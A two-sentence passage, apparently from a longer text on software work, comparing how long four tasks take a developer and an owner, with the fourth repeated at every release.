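The first three take the developer perhaps a day. The fourth takes the owner only a few minutes, but she has to repeat it at every release.
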